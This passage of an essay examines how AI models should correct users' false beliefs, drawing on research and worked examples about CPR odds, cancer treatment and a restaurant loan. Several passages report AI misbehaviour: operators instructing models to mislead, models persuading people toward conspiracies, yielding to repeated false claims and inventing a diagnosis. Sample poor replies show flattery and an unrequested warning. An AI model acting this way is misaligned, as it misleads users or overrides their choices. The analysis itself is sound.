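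The most serious gap is in products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The rule against misleading users is a default, and OpenAI confirmed in March 2026 that explicit instructions can override defaults about truthfulness. A company selling an advance-directive tool to care homes could therefore instruct the model not to discuss survival rates, whereas a hospital manager can't release a doctor from the duty in *Montgomery* by giving a similar instruction. OpenAI points out that using its models to mislead people may break its separate usage policies, and it has promised never to use its own hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective. But the woman couldn't know which instructions her assistant had received.

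Models also don't always follow their company's written rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking had the highest compliance rate at 89%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 72% for GPT-4o. However, GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own, and newer models have since been released.

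These scores can't show how reliably a model follows any single rule, because the tests averaged fewer than three conversations for each part of the Spec. The conversations were also simple and everyday, without tricks. The woman's request looks similar, but a model can pass most such tests and still overlook a false belief that the user mentions only in passing.

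## What should an assistant say, step by step?

A doctor who discusses CPR on a hospital ward has usually examined the patient and read her notes, can see whether she is upset, and can come back the next day. An assistant helping the 74-year-old with her advance directive usually has only what she types. It can use much of what clinicians have learned, but not the parts that depend on knowing her.

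### What changes away from the bedside

Without an examination or a medical record, an assistant can't tell which survival rate is closest to her own chance. Hospitals can supply some of the missing information. Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding*, let 14 parents of children in intensive care question a chatbot that had information from their child's hospital record. But someone filling in a form at home will often be using an assistant that has no information about her health.

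It also can't see distress. Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, tested a voice chatbot with 55 emergency patients. When some of them became tearful, it gave replies such as "I completely understand", which clinicians learn to avoid because it claims an experience they haven't had. Research staff were in the room and a trained doctor was available. A user who is alone at midnight has neither. (Software doesn't always make people more anxious. The ASCO Post describes a trial before prostate cancer surgery in which an exploratory analysis suggested that AI help without a doctor's consultation could even reduce anxiety.)

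An assistant's mistakes also add up across its users. If 100,000 people a year asked it for help with a CPR request, and a slanted sentence changed one choice in fifty, 2,000 people would choose differently each year.

On the other hand, an assistant has time. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which emergency clinicians averaged about 16 minutes of direct contact with a patient, while a conversation that follows the standard guide to discussing serious illness often takes more than 20. An assistant can explain a figure for the fifth time without sounding tired, and the woman can take a week to think before she replies.

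She can also speak without her family or doctors listening, which may make it easier to admit what she is afraid of. But having relatives there sometimes helps. *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reports an interview with a social worker in Taiwan, where people usually attend planning consultations with relatives. The social worker described one person who said nothing throughout the consultation and chose every treatment. The relatives were shocked, kept asking questions afterwards, and learned that the person wanted to die with dignity. An assistant would probably have recorded the original choices, so it should suggest that the woman show her draft to her daughter.

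### Can a conversation with AI correct a false belief?

The best-known evidence concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. Belief fell by roughly 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

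The finding still looks sound, although *Science* has since published a warning about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 they released a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which has 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190 and still shows a fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

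Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested why these conversations work by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans.

| What participants received | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard conversation, with evidence | 10.9 |
| The AI informed them without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
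| They knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard conversation, with evidence | 14.6 |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Facts and reasoning seem to account for most of the change in people's beliefs. Without them, the model turned to stories and appeals to feeling, which changed beliefs much less. The other differences between versions could be due to chance. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so warmth or persuasive skill may still help a little.

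An assistant that tries to avoid steering people doesn't seem to lose much by informing them instead of persuading them, or by telling them why it raised the subject.

But the results don't show that a sentence or two would correct the woman's belief. Even the short conversations averaged 588 words and about 18 factual claims. People who had the standard conversation in the second experiment still rated their belief at 66 out of 100 afterwards, down from 81. They were also rating how sure they were that a statement was true, not estimating a chance. The woman could become less sure that CPR usually works without having a better estimate of how often it does.

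Simply contradicting her would probably do less to change her belief. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Conversations that addressed each person's own claim reduced belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Tailoring the argument to the person's values made no detectable difference.

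Researchers have also tried AI conversations on more ordinary mistakes. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), people still believed financial misconceptions less ten days after a conversation, but they tended to become neutral instead of rejecting them. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a conversation corrected misconceptions about psychology better than a textbook-style passage did, both immediately and after ten days, but there was no clear difference after two months. Correcting one misconception also didn't affect the other misconceptions people held, so a woman who learns the truth about CPR may still be wrong about ventilators.

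The same technique can spread false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models told to argue for conspiracy theories increased belief among people who were unsure about them. Telling the models to use only accurate information sharply reduced this effect. An assistant therefore needs to check its survival figure before deciding how to phrase it.

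### Does the right answer reach the user?

Users can come away without the right answer even when an assistant is able to give it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

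When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, that fell to about 69%, often because people had left out important details. Participants then left out about half of the correct suggestions, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, which was worse than people without a model did.

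These models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But part of the problem was that the models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and people couldn't tell which to believe. A survival rate is simpler to convey than a diagnosis, as long as the assistant doesn't include too many other facts with it.

Bean and colleagues also found that when two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Developers should therefore test a correction on many wordings of the same request.

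### Chatbots for planning care

Few researchers have tested AI with people making decisions about CPR or future care. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 49 of the 55 patients finished a roughly five-minute conversation with a chatbot about what mattered to them. They felt almost as well heard by the chatbot as by their doctors, with average ratings of 4.25 and 4.49 out of 5. The developers had barred the chatbot from discussing diagnosis or prognosis, but it made up a diagnosis in one conversation. The study had no comparison group, and it can't show how patients would react to survival figures.

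Hsu and colleagues built a planning website with three AI assistants that asked about values, answered questions and reviewed the consequences of each choice. In a comparison involving 12 people, the assistants improved knowledge and confidence, and 11 people preferred having them. The assistant that answered questions used material that doctors had checked, which a general assistant may not do.

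The trial closest to the woman's situation is harder to interpret. In *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned emergency patients with advanced cancer to receive advice from different sources. They conclude that a model's advice was no worse than clinicians' at influencing what patients wanted. Like a count of DNR orders, this result doesn't show whether patients made better choices. The researchers also credit the model with higher patient satisfaction, although they found no significant difference.

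Other work is at an earlier stage or has a different purpose. *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial with 60 relatives of care home residents in Hong Kong. Staff will read the chatbot's conversations every day, and a nurse will contact anyone who receives a wrong answer. *A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of a Novel AI Chatbot* (Beutel, Forsyth and colleagues) tested a chatbot that trains doctors to discuss code status.

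Participants in *What does a chatbot know about life* (2026) were open to using chatbots for the practical and factual parts of planning, but strongly preferred to have emotional conversations with a person.

### The procedure

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. It combines the clinicians' methods with the evidence on AI conversations, and some steps are only reasonable guesses.

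| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Do the task the user asked for | Inference, from her right to choose |
| If the choice may depend on a false belief, state the fact briefly | Trials support giving facts (Costello and colleagues), but not replies this short |
| Explain how a sensible person could have come to believe it | Laboratory experiments on other subjects; inference for CPR |
| Give a range, and say what would raise or lower it for this user | Trials of decision aids support giving figures; adjusting them in conversation is inference |
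| Ask what matters to the user | Part of the Swiss training, which worked as a package; no separate test |
| Leave the choice with the user | An ethical judgement, which a trial can't settle |
| Once the user understands the correction, stop repeating it | Inference |
| Suggest someone who can examine the case | Inference, from what the assistant can't know |

Few replies need all eight steps. If an assistant went through every step each time, its replies would be too long, and users could miss the one fact that matters. When a reply includes a draft, the assistant should put that fact above it, since the user may copy the draft and stop reading.

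### The advance directive

The 74-year-old believes CPR usually brings people back and asks for help wording her request for it. A poor reply would be: "CPR outcomes vary depending on many factors, so it's a good idea to speak to your doctor. Here's your statement." This doesn't correct her belief, though it sounds responsible. She could easily take "vary" to mean that CPR works 70% of the time for some people and 90% for others.

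It would be better to reply, "I can help with that. It may affect your choice to know that most people who have CPR don't live to leave hospital. People often expect better because the cases on television and in the news tend to be the ones that went well. Would you like the figures? If you want CPR, you could write, 'If my heart stops, I want CPR.' I can also add what you'd hope to get back to afterwards."

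This corrects her in one sentence and lets her decide whether to hear more. She also has her statement, so she doesn't need to argue for it.

If she asks for the figures, the assistant could say: "In the United States, about 10 of every 100 people whose hearts stop outside a hospital survive and go home. When it happens in a hospital, about 24 of every 100 do. Among people who are very frail or seriously ill, it can be fewer than 5 of every 100. Good health could put you above the average, but I can't say how far. Your doctor can tell you more about your own chances."

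Suppose she answers, "That's lower than I thought, but I still want them to try." She has understood, so the assistant should finish the document and offer to include the odds she had in mind.

### "No numbers, please"

A man with lung cancer that has spread to his liver starts chemotherapy on Monday. He asks for a list of questions for his oncologist and writes, "No numbers, please. I just want to know what to expect while it's curing me."

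A poor reply would be, "Of course, no numbers. Staying positive is so important while the treatment does its work. You could ask how soon you'll be back to normal." This reply leaves out the numbers, as promised, but it also confirms his belief that the treatment will cure him, which chemotherapy very rarely does at this stage. Quoting a survival rate "because you deserve to know" would be just as bad, since he has asked the assistant not to.

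He has declined numbers, but not an explanation of what the treatment is for. Hearing that before Monday may affect whether he wants it. A better reply would be: "I'll leave numbers out. I'd start by asking your oncologist, 'Is this treatment meant to cure the cancer, or to hold it back for a time?' When lung cancer has spread, treatment is usually meant to hold it back, but your oncologist can tell you what they hope it will do for you. I can explain more without figures, or we can go on to the side effects."

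The assistant should say this once, gently, and let him choose the next subject, because it can't see his face and so can't tell whether he is frightened or just dislikes statistics. Some people would consider even this too much, since he may have been asking to be left alone. If he replies, "Side effects, please", the assistant should talk about side effects. But it shouldn't treat that request as permanent. If he asks in three months how long he has, the assistant should answer.

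### The founder, who argues back

A woman is about to remortgage her house for $200,000 to open a restaurant. She asks for a budget that puts all of the money into the building and equipment, because she believes good restaurants hardly ever close.

The odds matter a great deal to her decision. Suppose she would lose the whole $200,000 if the restaurant failed. By the decision-threshold formula, a 90% chance of success makes the gamble worthwhile if success is worth more than about $22,000 to her. If the chance is 50%, success has to be worth more than $200,000. (She might recover some money if the restaurant closed, but losing a home could also hurt her more than its price suggests.)

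A poor reply would be: "What an exciting step! Here's a budget that puts every dollar to work." A better one would be: "Here's the budget you asked for, and another that keeps $50,000 in reserve. I added the second because only about half of new US businesses are still open after five years. The odds can look better than that because the restaurants you can visit are the ones that survived. I can't estimate your chances without knowing more about the rent, your experience and your likely customers. How much could you lose and still keep the house?"

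She is annoyed and writes that the assistant is wrong about her because she has never failed at anything. She also mentions that she has run a food stall at a profit on the same street for six years, and that a nearby company has signed a contract for daily lunches that would cover the rent.

Some of this is new evidence and some is only insistence. To tell them apart, the assistant can ask whether founders who succeed are more likely to be able to say the same thing than founders who fail:

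new odds of success = old odds × (how common it is among those who succeed ÷ how common it is among those who fail)

Suppose a founder's odds of success start at 1 to 1, or 50%. If a contract that covers the rent is three times as common among founders who succeed as among those who fail, having one raises her odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Confidence is probably about equally common in both groups, so it doesn't change her odds, however often she repeats it. The threefold figure is invented, and an assistant would rarely know the real one, but it can usually judge whether a fact should change the odds at all.

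It could reply: "The contract and your six years of trading do change my view. You already have customers and a way to pay the rent, so I expect your chances are better than average for a new business, though I can't put a number on them. I give less weight to your not having failed before, because many founders whose businesses closed were just as confident. How long does the contract last, and can the company cancel it? I'd ask an accountant to check that before you sign the mortgage."

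Assistants don't always manage this. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which the same false statement came up repeatedly in a conversation. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, depending on the model, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. But an assistant that never changed its position would also fail the founder, because it would ignore her contract.

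If she writes back only to say that she still disagrees, the assistant should help with the budget and leave the survival rate alone.

### The novelist

A novelist pastes in a scene where a lifeguard drags a man out of a lake and gives him CPR. The man coughs, opens his eyes and asks for his daughter. The novelist wants tighter dialogue.

A good reply would just tighten the dialogue in the novelist's CPR scene. It wouldn't add, "Please note that CPR is successful in only a minority of cases, and this scene may give readers unrealistic expectations." The novelist hasn't said anything about how often CPR works, one man's rescue doesn't imply that most people survive, and no one's treatment depends on the scene.

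The novelist should decide what the story needs, so the assistant should leave the note out. Scenes like this may be one reason people overestimate CPR, and an assistant that helps thousands of writers could make fiction more accurate by adding such notes. But it would be using the novelist's book to educate strangers without being asked, and hopeful scenes may also encourage bystanders to help.

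If the novelist asks whether the scene is realistic, the assistant should explain what would probably happen, which may also improve the scene: "He could survive, especially if the lifeguard reached him quickly, but he probably wouldn't wake up and talk straight away. It would be more realistic if he started breathing but stayed unconscious, and his daughter had to wait at the hospital to find out whether he'd recover."

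The novelist might then add, "Good, because my dad's filling in his CPR form this week, and I told him it nearly always works." The conversation is now about a real decision, so the assistant should correct the belief as it would for the 74-year-old.
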